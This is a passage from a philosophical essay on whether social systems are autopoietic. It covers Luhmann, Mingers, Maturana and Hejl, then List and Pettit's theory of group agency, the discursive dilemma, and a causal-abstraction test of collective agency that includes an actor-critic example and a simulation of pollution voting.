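These replies do not show that a legal system meets the original definition, which requires a topological domain. A legal system would also fail the six-point test, because legal communications do not join together to form an enclosure. The disagreement is partly about words. Mingers points out that Varela and Luhmann both accepted that a system can be closed and self-referential without physical production, but Varela kept the word "autopoietic" for living physical systems, while Luhmann also used it for social systems and minds. They also disagreed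 substantively about whether one communication can produce another.

### Who produces a communication

Mingers, a British systems theorist, argues that anyone who claims a social system is autopoietic must identify its components and the processes that produce them, show that the system makes its own boundary, and do both without changing the concept of autopoiesis. He credits Luhmann with naming a component and using it consistently. But he thinks that saying communications produce communications may be "stretching the notion of production too far", since one communication may stimulate another without generating it. For example, a tenant's email can prompt a reply that the landlord, not the email, produces.

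Luhmann's first defence is that something can be necessary for a process without producing it. Human life requires the narrow range of temperatures at which water is liquid, but we don't say that the temperature produces our cells. On this view, communication likewise requires people with working minds without being produced by them. The analogy is weak, because a mind contributes much more to a particular communication than a background condition does. The landlord chooses between apologising and threatening eviction, whereas temperature makes no such choice between proteins.

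A better defence starts from the definition of communication. The landlord's typing is not yet a communication, because someone else has to understand it. Poli reports that Luhmann's followers conclude from this that no communication belongs to any one individual. That rules out a single author, but two people could still produce the communication together, as two singers perform a duet. The definition therefore does not show that communications produce themselves.

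The strongest reply is that an utterance is the kind of component it is only because of its place among other communications. If a judge says "judgment for the tenant" over dinner, she makes the same sounds as she would in court, but they are not a ruling because they lack the same place among other legal communications. In *Extracts from Luhmann*, Luhmann says that the network of communication produces the synthesis of information, utterance and understanding, and denies that consciousness does so by some inherent power. On this view, a legal system makes rulings out of sounds and gestures that come from outside it, much as a cell builds proteins partly from imported amino acids.

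This reply shows that people cannot make rulings without a legal system, but not that the system makes the rulings. The rules of football make a ball crossing a line count as a goal, but a striker still scores it. An enzyme, by contrast, both determines which reaction takes place and carries it out. In law, earlier communications determine what counts as a ruling, while people make the rulings. Whether this is production depends on how closely one thinks production must resemble what happens in a cell.

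Luhmann could answer that he never meant production in the causal sense. He separated autopoiesis from causal explanation and used the term only to mean that each operation in a system follows on from others in it. He admitted that the concept explains little by itself, beyond implying that researchers should start with the operations that reproduce the system. This answers the objection, but it gives up much of what production meant for the cell, where it explained how the components came to exist.

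Mingers has another objection, which this answer does not meet. Luhmann used the term "interpenetration" to describe how one event can belong to two systems at once. The landlord's reply, for example, is part of both his own mental life and a correspondence, and it has a different past and future in each. Mingers accepts this description but objects that it provides no mechanism, because it traces the order of communications and leaves out what is happening in the people when each one occurs. He compares it to a study of email that tracks messages around a network without considering their content or the senders' motives. Such a study could accurately record the messages between landlord and tenant without explaining why the tenant sued.

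### Whether meaning can do a membrane's work

Mingers is more sympathetic to Luhmann on boundaries. He grants that distinguishing legal communications from others could create a clear division, even without boundary components, but he doubts that real communications divide so neatly. Signing a loan agreement starts a transfer of money and also creates a legal obligation. A research council's grant is a payment that also says something about the recipient's academic standing. People take part in all the subsystems at once, so their economic decisions also reflect political and legal considerations.

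A follower of Luhmann would say that the signature counts as two communications because it connects to two sequences. It leads to repayments and further lending in the economy, and to claims, defences and perhaps a judgment in law. The sequences can diverge, as when a court declares the contract void after the borrower has spent the money. This answer works fairly well for the loan agreement, but less well for a judge who favours a party for political reasons and then writes a ruling full of proper citations. Her ruling uses the legal code throughout, but the code did not keep politics out of her decision.

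A membrane keeps most outside molecules out and the cell's own molecules in. Legal rules can keep things out in a similar way, by limiting which reasons count. If a judge writes that a landlord should win because he is her friend, a higher court will probably set the ruling aside. But nothing in law closely matches the way a membrane keeps molecules in. When the ring in the 1974 model breaks, the particles inside still exist and can drift away. If people stopped using law's code, the distinction between legal and illegal, there would be no legal communications left to disperse. The code is a feature of every legal communication, so it cannot enclose them as a separate structure would.

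The legal code distinguishes law from other things, but on its own it also fails McMullin's test of keeping two identically organised networks apart, since French and English courts both use it. The two systems stay separate because each country's courts give authority to their own statutes and precedents and treat foreign law as something a party may have to prove. The problem is harder where several legal orders share a territory. In *Using Systems Theory to Study Legal Pluralism*, Nobles and Schiff consider what follows if law is whatever applies the legal code. A religious court or a village council may then be law as much as the state's courts are. Nobles and Schiff use structural coupling to describe the special relation between state law and violence.

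### Rules as components instead of communications

Mingers also tests two social theories that include people. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens held that people draw on shared rules and resources when they act, and that their actions maintain those rules and resources. Someone who orders coffee in English uses the language and unintentionally helps to keep it in use. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar held that society exists before any individual does, and that people reproduce or transform it but don't create it from nothing. The two disagreed about whether social structure is separate from people's activity, but Mingers thinks their accounts can be combined.

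Mingers then looks for the components of an autopoietic system in the combined theory. He rules out people, because biological processes produce them. He also rules out actions, because social structure limits what people can do without producing what they actually do, just as grammar limits what a speaker can say without determining which sentences she says. The remaining candidates are the rules, resources, positions and practices that make up the structure itself. People mostly rework these instead of making new ones, but Mingers points out that a cell also recombines atoms that already exist. He concludes, against Varela, that a society can have both components and processes that produce them.

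Closure is harder to establish. In a cell, molecules act on molecules to make more molecules. Rules need people to apply or change them, so the circular process involves two levels, structure and action. Mingers does not think this excludes closure, and gives the example of Nomic, a game that Peter Suber devised to illustrate how laws make laws. On each turn a player proposes a change to the rules, and the players vote on it. The current rules determine which changes are valid, so at any point the players can tell what belongs to the game.

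Mingers is more lenient with Nomic than with Luhmann. The rules of Nomic change only because players propose and vote, just as communications follow one another only because people speak and listen. If rules that depend on players can count as self-producing, it is hard to see why communications that depend on people cannot. Mingers can fairly say that the combined theory describes people's part in the process, while Luhmann's mostly leaves it out. That omission makes Luhmann's theory a poorer explanation of social life, but it does not make communications any less self-producing than rules.

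Most of society lacks the clear boundaries of a game. Giddens proposed that a society has a common set of practices, a sense of shared identity and a territory to which it can claim a right. Mingers replies that practices vary as much within a modern society as between societies, and that the same person may feel Mancunian, English, British or European depending on the company. He therefore calls his conclusion agnosticism. He does not claim that social systems in general are autopoietic, nor does he follow Varela in calling them organisationally closed but not autopoietic, because organisational closure also requires a boundary. He allows that particular social systems might qualify as autopoietic, and calls for empirical work to find them. Law is a promising candidate because, much like Nomic, it has explicit rules about which rules are valid.

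### Stafford Beer, Zeleny and the exchange of 2015

Stafford Beer also claimed that institutions are autopoietic, but he meant something different from Luhmann. *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems* (Mingers, 1995) quotes Beer's statement that "human societies are biological systems", whereas Luhmann said that social systems are neither alive nor made of living parts. Beer based his claim on how institutions survive, while Luhmann's argument was about how they operate from one communication to the next. Showing that a hospital is not an organism would therefore refute Beer's claim but not Luhmann's.

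Milan Zeleny, an economist who had written on social autopoiesis since the 1970s, disagreed with Luhmann in the opposite direction. In *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only* he argues that every organism is a society of interacting components, so all autopoiesis is social and the word "social" may one day seem redundant. His components are physical things that act, from parts of cells up to human beings, and he contrasts them with mere labels and descriptions. Even if every self-producing system is a society, it does not follow that every society is self-producing, so one would still have to show separately that a firm produces itself.

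Zeleny commented on an article by Cadenas and Arnold (2015), *The Autopoiesis of Social Systems and its Criticisms*, which defends Luhmann's extension of autopoiesis beyond biology. Other commentators were less sympathetic to the article. *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?* objects that it leaves unclear which concept of autopoiesis would justify the extension, or why social theory needs the concept at all. *Missing* argues that autopoiesis is the wrong tool for studying human societies, that it overlooks important aspects of them, and that this use damages the concept itself. Maturana also commented, rejecting how Luhmann defined the social.

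In their reply, the two defenders said that systems research has always grown by unorthodox borrowing, and that Luhmann was not bound by the limits Maturana and his followers set. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only biologists may decide what "autopoiesis" means, but it does not address the complaint about which concept is in use. A legal system may well be autopoietic if "production" means determining what counts as a ruling, but probably is not if it means doing the work of making one.

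## Maturana's and Hejl's view that the members come first

Luhmann put human beings outside society, in its environment. Maturana objected that a society exists only because living beings live together, so a theory that leaves them out is no longer about society. His own account predated this dispute. He had wanted to add an appendix on society and ethics to the original essay on autopoiesis, but he and Varela never agreed on its contents. In 1980 he published his ideas alone, in his introduction to their joint book and in an essay called "Man and Society".

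### Unities of the first, second and third order

Two living things are coupled when they interact repeatedly and each triggers changes in the other, while both remain the kind of thing they are. Maturana called a cell a first-order unity and a multicellular organism, which consists of coupled cells, a second-order unity. Organisms can also couple to form a third-order unity, such as a herd or a family.

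Maturana and Varela, in *Árvore do Conhecimento*, the Portuguese edition of *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), give the example of certain African birds that share a melody in pairs. One bird sings a phrase and its mate continues, though each seems to sing the whole melody. Each pair develops its own melody over its time together.

A third-order unity may last only a short time, but its members can do things together that none could do alone. When someone approaches a herd of mountain antelope, the dominant male leads the females and young down into a valley and up the next hill. Another male stays behind on the nearest hilltop to watch the intruder, and rejoins the others once they have arrived. The herd therefore keeps the intruder in view even while most of the animals cannot see him.

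Maturana did not think this made the herd autopoietic. Becerra and Giordano (2019) write in *Sistemas, sociología y constructivismo en el debate entre Maturana y Luhmann* that he explicitly refused to call any third-order system autopoietic.

### How a society changes

Maturana defined a society as a group of living beings whose interactions, as they keep themselves alive, form the medium in which they continue to live. Villagers, for example, get food, shelter and company by dealing with one another, and those dealings make up the village. Ten passengers whose combined weight sets off a lift's alarm also act as a unit, but not as a society, because ten sacks of flour would have had the same effect.

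A person therefore joins a society by starting to behave as its members do towards one another, and leaves by stopping. The same person can belong to several societies at once, such as a family, a club and a nation.

Maturana thought societies were conservative, because people who grow up in one learn the conduct that keeps it going. New ways of relating to others have to come from experiences outside the accepted pattern, so he described social creativity as antisocial in the society where it occurs. He concluded that a human society can change only if its members and their conduct change. He also wrote that "a revolution is a revolution only if it is an ethical revolution". The change has to be sincere, because people under pressure can pretend to have the required qualities and stop pretending when the pressure ends.

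The view that the members come first is partly true by definition, since a society made of conduct cannot change unless some of that conduct changes. But it is doubtful that the members themselves must change first. If a flood destroys the only bridge between two halves of a village, people will soon trade and marry differently, even though nobody's character had changed when the bridge fell. Maturana could reply that the villagers change as they adapt, but in that case their relations changed first.

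Maturana also held that societies left to themselves drift towards totalitarianism. The relations that become fixed are those that keep the society stable, whether or not they are good for its members, and fixing them means restricting what people do outside them. In his view, only a deliberate ethical choice can prevent this. He cited no historical cases, and the claim would be hard to test against any, because he could attribute any increase in a society's freedom to such a choice.

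### What a society owes its members

Maturana argued that because a society exists only through its members' living, someone whose own living is not essential to how he takes part is not a member, and the society is merely using him. If he cannot leave because his life is at stake, he is suffering what Maturana called social abuse. In a passage quoted by Whitaker, "Man and Society" applies this to capitalism, in which a worker is not a member of the productive society that pays him and "only works for it". Maturana, like Luhmann, therefore places many of a firm's employees outside it, but he regards this as a wrong done to them.

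The argument does not establish that a society owes anything to each individual member. A society needs living members, but it may not need any particular one. An army, for example, can replace its dead. Maturana seems to have recognised this gap, because he said that a society that treats nobody as dispensable is a product of human art, which people would have to choose.

Maturana later narrowed his use of the word "social". In 1980 he listed an army among the social systems a person might belong to and treated totalitarian societies as undesirable societies. In later work, as Becerra and Giordano report, he confined the social to relations in which people accept one another, which he called love, and excluded relations of obedience. In a 2001 interview in *Sind soziale Systeme autopoietisch?*, he told Pörksen that a system that rules out complaint is a tyranny and not a social system. By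 this definition, no society enslaves its members, but a historian would still need another word for a system such as a slave plantation.

### The argument with Luhmann about people

Maturana and Luhmann discussed their differences in a joint seminar in Bielefeld around 1990. Maturana shared Mingers's objection that communications lead to more communications only with the help of people. Aragón (2011) points out in *La teoría de sistemas autopoiéticos* that communication would then be allopoietic.

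Maturana also thought that Luhmann was wrong to start with the concept of autopoiesis. After listening for three days to a conference at the London School of Economics on whether social systems are autopoietic, he asked which features of a social system had raised the question. He wanted researchers to study social life first and then see whether the concept fitted.

Maturana's objection was also political. In a conversation recorded by Heiseler (2008), he recalled that the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had welcomed autopoiesis because it showed what social systems were. Maturana had answered that if they were autopoietic, "I want to get out immediately". His reason, which Aragón quotes, was that every process in an autopoietic system helps to maintain the whole, so individuals would have to submit to preserve the system's identity. He told Pörksen that people who cannot object to their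 treatment have the status of slaves.

This is a good reason to resist Stafford Beer's view of institutions as living things, if people are their parts. It is a weaker objection to Luhmann, who treated people as part of society's surroundings. In his theory, people do not have to serve society, just as a cell's surroundings do not have to serve the cell. Maturana's other complaint, that the theory has no place for people who protest, is stronger. Luhmann could answer that a protest is a communication and so belongs to society, but the theory would still leave out the suffering that led to it.

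Luhmann told Maturana that he left people out of his theory because he could not make universal statements if he included them. Maturana replied that one could also include people and accept the uncertainty they bring. Becerra and Giordano report that Luhmann complained in print that Maturana's approach reduced a society to a "collection" of interacting living systems.

The complaint is unfair to Maturana's definition, which requires a lasting pattern of interaction, but large societies do pose a difficulty for him. He said that a society arises from repeated interactions among the same individuals, yet a taxpayer in one city and a pensioner in another may never meet. Luhmann can connect them through laws and payments more easily than Maturana can.

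Luhmann also appealed to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who separated a language, which is social, from the speech of individuals. Aragón quotes Luhmann as arguing that communication produces its own distinctions, which can be explained without reference to organisms, and as attributing Maturana's resistance to emotion. Maturana's feelings about human beings do not affect whether he was right, and the comparison with language only partly supports Luhmann. No single speaker can decide what "dog" means in English, but the word would mean nothing if nobody used it. A language therefore depends on its speakers as a group, though not on any one of them, and Maturana's argument needed only that kind of dependence.

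### The scale of independence

By 1987 Maturana and Varela had reached what Whitaker calls "a sort of compromise" about social systems. In *The Tree of Knowledge* they treated organisms and societies as broadly similar, because both consist of coupled living things, and ranked them by how much autonomy their components have. The cells of an organism have the least and the people in a human society have the most, with the members of insect colonies and other animal groups in between.

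"Autonomy" here means how far a component can exist and act apart from its role in the whole. It cannot mean organisational closure, because a liver cell is as closed as a free-living amoeba but belongs at the bottom of the scale.

Maturana and Varela gave an anatomical reason for placing insects below other social animals. An insect's outer skeleton limits its size and therefore the size of its nervous system, so individual insects vary little in behaviour and learn little. Vertebrates can grow larger and behave more flexibly. Some baboons are irritable and others adventurous, so each troop has its own character. Human beings also have language, which lets them step back from their groups and judge them.

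The scale does not make clear what counts as independence. It could mean surviving alone or behaving in varied ways, and a human baby cannot survive alone although its species ranks highest. Survival also depends on the surroundings, since technicians can keep some human cells alive in a dish for years. Independence can also differ from group to group, since a person who can easily leave her employer could hardly give up every group whose language she speaks. Without a way to weigh these factors against one another, nobody could say whether monks in a strict monastery are more independent than baboons in a troop.

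It is also unclear whether the top of the scale describes human societies or sets a standard for them. Maturana had said that societies drift towards totalitarianism, which would move them down the scale towards organisms. A ranking of actual societies would have to place some of them well below the top. If the ranking instead states how much freedom people ought to have, it is a moral claim that biology alone cannot support.

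### Hejl's three categories

The German sociologist Peter Hejl also started from individuals, but he defined his terms more strictly. In *Towards a Theory of Social Systems* (1984), he distinguished three kinds of system that writers on autopoiesis had tended to conflate. He denied that social systems belong to any of them, for reasons that Whitaker summarises.

A self-organising system arises spontaneously when the starting conditions and limits are right, as when a thin layer of oil, heated from below, forms a honeycomb of circulating cells. Hejl held that societies do not arise spontaneously in this way and can take far more forms than such natural systems can. His claim fits a company that its founders set up by deed better than it fits a footpath across a field, which nobody plans and which each walker makes easier for the next to follow. But Hejl concluded only that self-organisation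 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a social system, and the company is enough to show that it is not necessary.

A self-maintaining system consists of self-organising systems that produce one another in a closed circle, as the processes in a living body do. Hejl argued that societies are not self-maintaining, because they do not directly make the people in them, since existing people make new people. Another reason is that the same person belongs to several social systems and can withdraw from any of them.

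A self-referential system organises the states of its components in a closed way, without necessarily making the components. Hejl's example was the brain, in which the activity of some nerve cells determines the activity of others, although the brain alone does not maintain its physical structure. This kind of system comes closest to a society, since colleagues constantly affect what one another think and do. But an employee, unlike a nerve cell, can resign, and she also belongs to other groups. Her family or church may influence her state of mind at work more than anyone in the office does.

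Hejl therefore invented a fourth category and called social systems "syn-referential". Their members have come to share certain ways of seeing things through interacting, and they interact with respect to these. He called this sharing "parallelization". A person is a component only to the extent that she takes part in it. For example, the members of a chess club make up the club insofar as they share an understanding of the rules, the fixtures and manners at the board. Their views on other matters, such as marriage, are not part of the club unless they start to affect the chess.

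Hejl still allowed that a social system can be operationally closed, provided one explains the closure by what the members do. This puts him closer to Varela than his three denials suggest, although Hejl insisted on tracing the closure through the members' minds.

### Whether the freedom to leave rules out a unity

Whitaker takes Hejl's analysis to show that treating a society as an independent unity is a mistake, because it credits the whole with properties that belong to its members. But the fact that people belong to several groups at once does not prove this. Two words in a crossword can share a letter, and each is still a single word. Similarly, a choir and a jury can share a member and remain distinct groups, as long as people can tell which of the member's actions belong to each.

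Components can also leave a unity without dissolving it, as molecules leave a cell all the time. Hejl could answer that molecules do not choose to leave and cannot live on their own. But some larger bodies have parts that can. The cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* live separately as amoebae until food runs short, then gather into a slug that crawls as a single body. If an experimenter breaks up the slug and supplies food, the cells can return to living alone. The slug is still one thing while it lasts, even though its cells could live without it.

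The freedom to leave does affect how the group stays together. Whitaker notes that Hejl first defined society by its members' self-preservation but later dropped the idea, because people who stop taking part in a social system do not usually die. A choir lasts only while enough singers keep deciding to come, and each may do so for reasons unrelated to the choir. Its unity is looser than an organism's, but it is still a unity if its rehearsals, concerts and recruitment of new singers keep one another going.

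A looser unity may also be enough for some theories of group minds. Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and Braathen (2016), in *Social systems*, start from Luhmann and argue that social organisations are "concrete, non-metaphorical, cognitive agents". The fact that staff can resign does not by itself refute their argument.

People can leave a choir easily, a country with difficulty and a labour camp not at all. If being free to leave makes a unity looser, the camp is a tighter unity than the choir. By Maturana's standard, the camp is also less of a society, because its inmates are abused. A government that closed its borders and punished dissent might make its country more like an organism. Maturana's ethical objection to these actions does not show that this description is false.

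## The view that a group is an agent if it acts like one

Varela, Luhmann, Maturana and Hejl all asked what a group's parts are, what makes them, and how easily they can leave. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set those questions aside. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they argued that companies, courts, churches and governments can have beliefs and aims of their own and act on them. In their view, a group that does so is a group agent, whether or not it makes its own parts or has organisational closure.

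### The three conditions

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), the book treats three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes them in full. In short, an agent has:

1. representational states, which depict how things are in its environment;
2. motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be;
3. the capacity to process both, so that it intervenes when the environment fails to match what it requires.

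A robot that keeps a warehouse aisle clear would meet these conditions. Its camera detects where the boxes are, its program specifies an empty aisle, and it moves a box whenever the two differ. A bakery company can meet them too. Its accounts record that the price of flour has risen, its budget sets a profit target, and its buyers switch to a cheaper mill when the accounts show the company will miss that target. The clerk who keeps the accounts may not know the target, so no one person need hold both the company's belief and its aim.

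List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that calling a group an agent can be more than a figure of speech. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by assuming that it pursues profit, and scholars of international relations often model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List holds that if an explanation needs a property, there is a provisional reason to think the property is real, as there is for electromagnetic fields. The argument doesn't apply to every group. Ascribing aims to the pedestrians who happen to be in a street explains nothing, and when workers strike together, List attributes the agency to the individual workers.

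The "cannot do without" standard is demanding. A patient historian might explain a price rise from the memos and meetings that led to it, without mentioning the firm's aims. List could answer that this account would miss something, because the firm would probably have raised its price whoever had attended the meetings. This answer works well for a firm with settled procedures, but less well for one whose owner decides everything, because the owner's aims then explain as much as the firm's would.

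*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an objection by the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez. Velasquez held that a company's actions always originate in its members, who have real intentions because they have conscious minds. In his view, people ascribe intentions to the company itself in an "as-if" sense, by analogy or because the law requires it. But List's conditions do not mention consciousness, and the warehouse robot meets them without being conscious. Anyone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will reject the conditions for both robots and companies, and no further fact about how companies work would change that.

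List treats robots and companies as parallel cases. He thinks agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", which makes a group agent a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of circuits. Dai shows how a large language model could qualify as an agent. Its weights and activations represent how things are, its prompt and fine-tuning supply its motivation, and it intervenes by generating text. List notes that people make up a group agent but usually only design an AI system and set it going. The AI system may therefore carry on without them, while a company stops if all its members stop.

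### Why a group cannot simply follow its majority

A group agent needs a way to reach consistent beliefs, because beliefs that contradict one another are a poor guide to action. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) showed that majority voting can produce inconsistent group beliefs even when each member's own beliefs are consistent.

They took their first case from legal scholars. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

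| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The court contradicts itself if it adopts every majority view, even though no individual judge does. It would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. This happens because the majorities consist of different judges. The first and second judges find that there was a contract, and the first and third find that the defendant broke it. Only the first accepts both findings, so only the first holds him liable.

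To be consistent, the court has to overrule a majority of its judges on at least one question. It can let the votes on p and q settle the verdict, and find the defendant liable although two of the three judges think he isn't. Or it can clear him and give up either p or q, though most of the judges accept each of them.

A group's decision can even conflict with the view of every member. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so each point passes by two votes to one, but all three oppose the sacrifice. If the company bases its decision on the votes on each point, it will buy the guard even though none of its members supports doing so.

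Voting on one matter at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions limit which answers are consistent, unless it revises one of them.

A more sophisticated voting rule will not help either. List and Pettit considered rules that accept any consistent opinions from the members, give all members equal weight and treat all propositions alike. They proved that no such rule can always produce a collective view that is complete, consistent and includes whatever follows from it. The table shows why for three members. Two judges support p, two support q, and two support "not both p and q". A rule that treats members and propositions alike must accept all three statements or none of them. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts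 itself. If it accepts none, it must accept "both p and q" to have a complete view, but p follows from that and the court has not accepted p. For any group of two or more, some pattern of votes makes every such rule fail.

Groups can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its requirements. Members can discuss their opinions until these line up on a single scale from left to right, and majority voting among an odd number of members then gives consistent results. They can let a chairman decide, so that members no longer have equal weight. They can treat some propositions as premises and derive the rest, as the court does when it reasons from p and q. Or they can accept only what a very large majority supports and leave everything else undecided. With three propositions at issue, the majority has to exceed two-thirds, which in a court of three means unanimity, so the court might decide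 very little.

Whitaker complained that treating a society as an independent unity credits the whole with properties that belong to its members. This complaint does not apply to the employees' company, because no member holds the view the company acts on. The members' votes and the rule for combining them still determine that view, but nobody could work it out just by asking each member about the sacrifice. This is not enough to make the company an agent, since a spreadsheet could apply the same rule without ever contradicting itself and would have no aims.

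### Testing a group by changing its circumstances

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. This test doesn't involve looking for the group's beliefs and aims, which may be hard to find if the group keeps no minutes and passes no budget. They worry in particular that several simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has.

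Prediction here includes what would happen if someone changed the circumstances. For example, a boulder and a courier may both be heading for a village, but if someone builds a wall in the way, the boulder will stop at the wall and the courier will walk around it. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues similarly understand agency as behaving as though one were trying to steer the world in a particular direction.

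Jørgensen and colleagues make the test exact by using causal games, which are diagrams of situations where one or more parties decide something. Squares represent decisions, circles chance events, diamonds payoffs, and arrows what affects what. Each decision, chance event and payoff has a mechanism, the rule that fixes how it behaves. The mechanism of a dice throw is a set of probabilities, and the mechanism of a decision is a policy. An investigator can change one mechanism, for example by altering a payoff with a tax, and see which policies change in response. A decision belongs to an agent with a certain goal if its policy is the best available way of serving that goal, whatever the other mechanisms are.

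Causal abstraction means replacing a detailed causal model with a simpler one that still gives the right answers. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and leave out the molecules. It takes two translations. The first, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and the second, ω, turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. The simple model M* is an abstraction of the detailed model M if, for every change y that ω can translate:

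distribution of τ(V) in M after y = distribution of V* in M* after ω(y)

V and V* are the variables of the two models, M and M*. Suppose that M contains a country's citizens, M* contains only the country, and y is a tax on some of the citizens. An investigator could work out how the citizens react to the tax and to one another, and then derive the result for the country. Or she could translate the tax into a change in what the country wants, and calculate what a country with those wants would do. The condition holds if both methods give the same answer for every such tax, and also when nobody changes anything. If it holds and M* has a single agent in place of the citizens, the citizens form a collective agent.

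A group's members can want the same thing without forming a collective agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get two points if they both choose 1, one point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate players can also get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The pair is not a collective agent by this standard, because the two-player model allows an outcome that the single-agent model rules out. It becomes one if each player chooses on the correct assumption that the other will adapt.

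### An agent made of an actor and a critic

The actor-critic method is a common way of training a program by reward. One part of the program, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the other part, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. The program as a whole seems to pursue reward, but neither part has reward as its goal. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, and the critic's score depends on how accurate that prediction is.

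Such a program might control the vent of a greenhouse and get a reward when the plants thrive. The greenhouse is warm on 70 per cent of days with the vent closed and on 20 per cent with it open. Tomatoes thrive on 90 per cent of warm days and 10 per cent of cool ones. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for closing the vent and 0.26 for opening it, so the actor closes it. If the gardener then plants a crop with the opposite needs, the predictions become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor opens the vent. A single agent that wanted the plants to thrive would also have closed the vent for the tomatoes and opened it for the new crop.

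Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the match holds for every setting of the probabilities in a model with two actions and two states. Their simple model leaves out the critic and contains one agent whose goal is reward. A standard test, applied to the detailed diagram, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world (here, the temperature), because the actor's payoff depends only on the prediction. The simple model explains why the pair influences the temperature anyway.

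The proof assumes that the critic has finished learning. Just after the gardener changes the crop, the critic still makes predictions for tomatoes and the actor keeps the vent closed. The theory describes where the parts end up once each has adjusted to the other, so it may not fit a group whose members never stop adjusting.

### Whether anything would pass

An observer with enough freedom in choosing the goal can describe almost anything as pursuing one. A stone at the bottom of a well, for example, does exactly what it would do if it wanted to be there. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that if every outcome satisfies the supposed goal equally, then every policy serves it as well as possible, and everything counts as an agent. They answer that such a description makes no false predictions, but also no informative ones.

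They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same immediate inputs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The greenhouse program meets this definition because it closes the vent for one crop and opens it for another, while the stone does not because it lies there whatever else changes.

On its own, the definition is still too broad. A river may cut a new channel when rainfall patterns change. If an observer supposes that the river is indifferent between all outcomes, every channel serves its "goal" equally well, and the river meets the definition of a non-trivial agent. Only the requirement of prediction excludes it, because supposing that the river is indifferent does not help predict where the new channel will run. To show that something is an agent, an observer must first specify a goal that some behaviour would fail to serve.

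### Parts that cannot add up to an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents. Their proposition applies when the parts keep the same policies whatever happens to the other mechanisms, the simple model never merges different inputs to the group's behaviour into one, and every possible change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

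If no part ever changes its policy, the same inputs always lead to the same actions, or to the same probabilities of them. Translating the group into the simple model preserves this, as long as different inputs stay different. The group's policy in the simple model therefore never changes. A non-trivial agent's policy must change at least once, so the group is not one. For example, a street of lamps on fixed timers is not an agent, even if the lighting looks well coordinated.

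Merging inputs can create a false appearance of agency. For example, gatekeepers might always admit residents and never admit strangers. If residents make up a quarter of arrivals one week and three-quarters the next, and the simple model records only that someone arrived, the gatekeepers will seem to have become more welcoming even though their rule hasn't changed.

The proposition could reassure somebody who builds a system from simple components, but it covers few human groups, because people adjust to what happens around them. It also does not imply that members that adjust will form an agent. The two players failed to form one when they got stuck at 0.

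### Five countries vote on pollution

Few groups will match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some of them come. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's payoff is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is her own country's pollution and Q is the total for all five. Her country's pollution benefits her up to a point, while the total harms her. The values of a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen.

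The simple model contains five countries and no citizens. Each country is an agent with a payoff of the form Aq − Bq² − DQ². The researchers lowered the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate them into changes in each country's payoff, then tested the resulting predictions on 500 new changes in taste. A baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before the change.

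| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the agent model | Agent model's error compared with the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | about 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | about 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | about 9% higher |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country adopts the level with the highest total payoff for its citizens. The sum of payoffs of the form aq − bq² − dQ² has the same form, so each country is exactly the kind of agent in the simple model. The match was therefore certain before the simulation began, and the small remaining error reflects how well the network learned the translation. The result is useful as a check on the method but is little evidence about voting.

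Median voting is more informative because nothing guarantees that a country adopting its citizens' median vote will behave as if it had a payoff of the assumed form. The agent model's error was still almost nine-tenths lower than the baseline's. This may be partly because the median voter is a citizen with a payoff of that form, although a tax can change which citizen is the median voter.

With a random dictator, the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen determine what each country does. The agent model did slightly worse than the baseline, which was a constant guess. In any one draw the country acts on a coherent goal, but that goal is the chosen citizen's and changes with the next draw, so no fixed preferences for the country could predict it. Jørgensen and colleagues take the result to show how difficult it is to learn a translation for this rule. The network may have fitted noise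 in its training data, which would explain why it did worse than the baseline. A better network might have matched the baseline, but it could hardly have done much better while the dictator remained random.

The simulation shows that the agent model can predict far better than a guess that ignores the change. The researchers did not compare it with a model without agents, such as a network trained to predict pollution levels directly from citizens' preferences, so the simulation does not show that the agent model predicts better than one of those. List's argument for the reality of group agents would need that comparison, because it requires that ascribing aims to a group be indispensable, not just useful.

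### What a defender of closure would find missing

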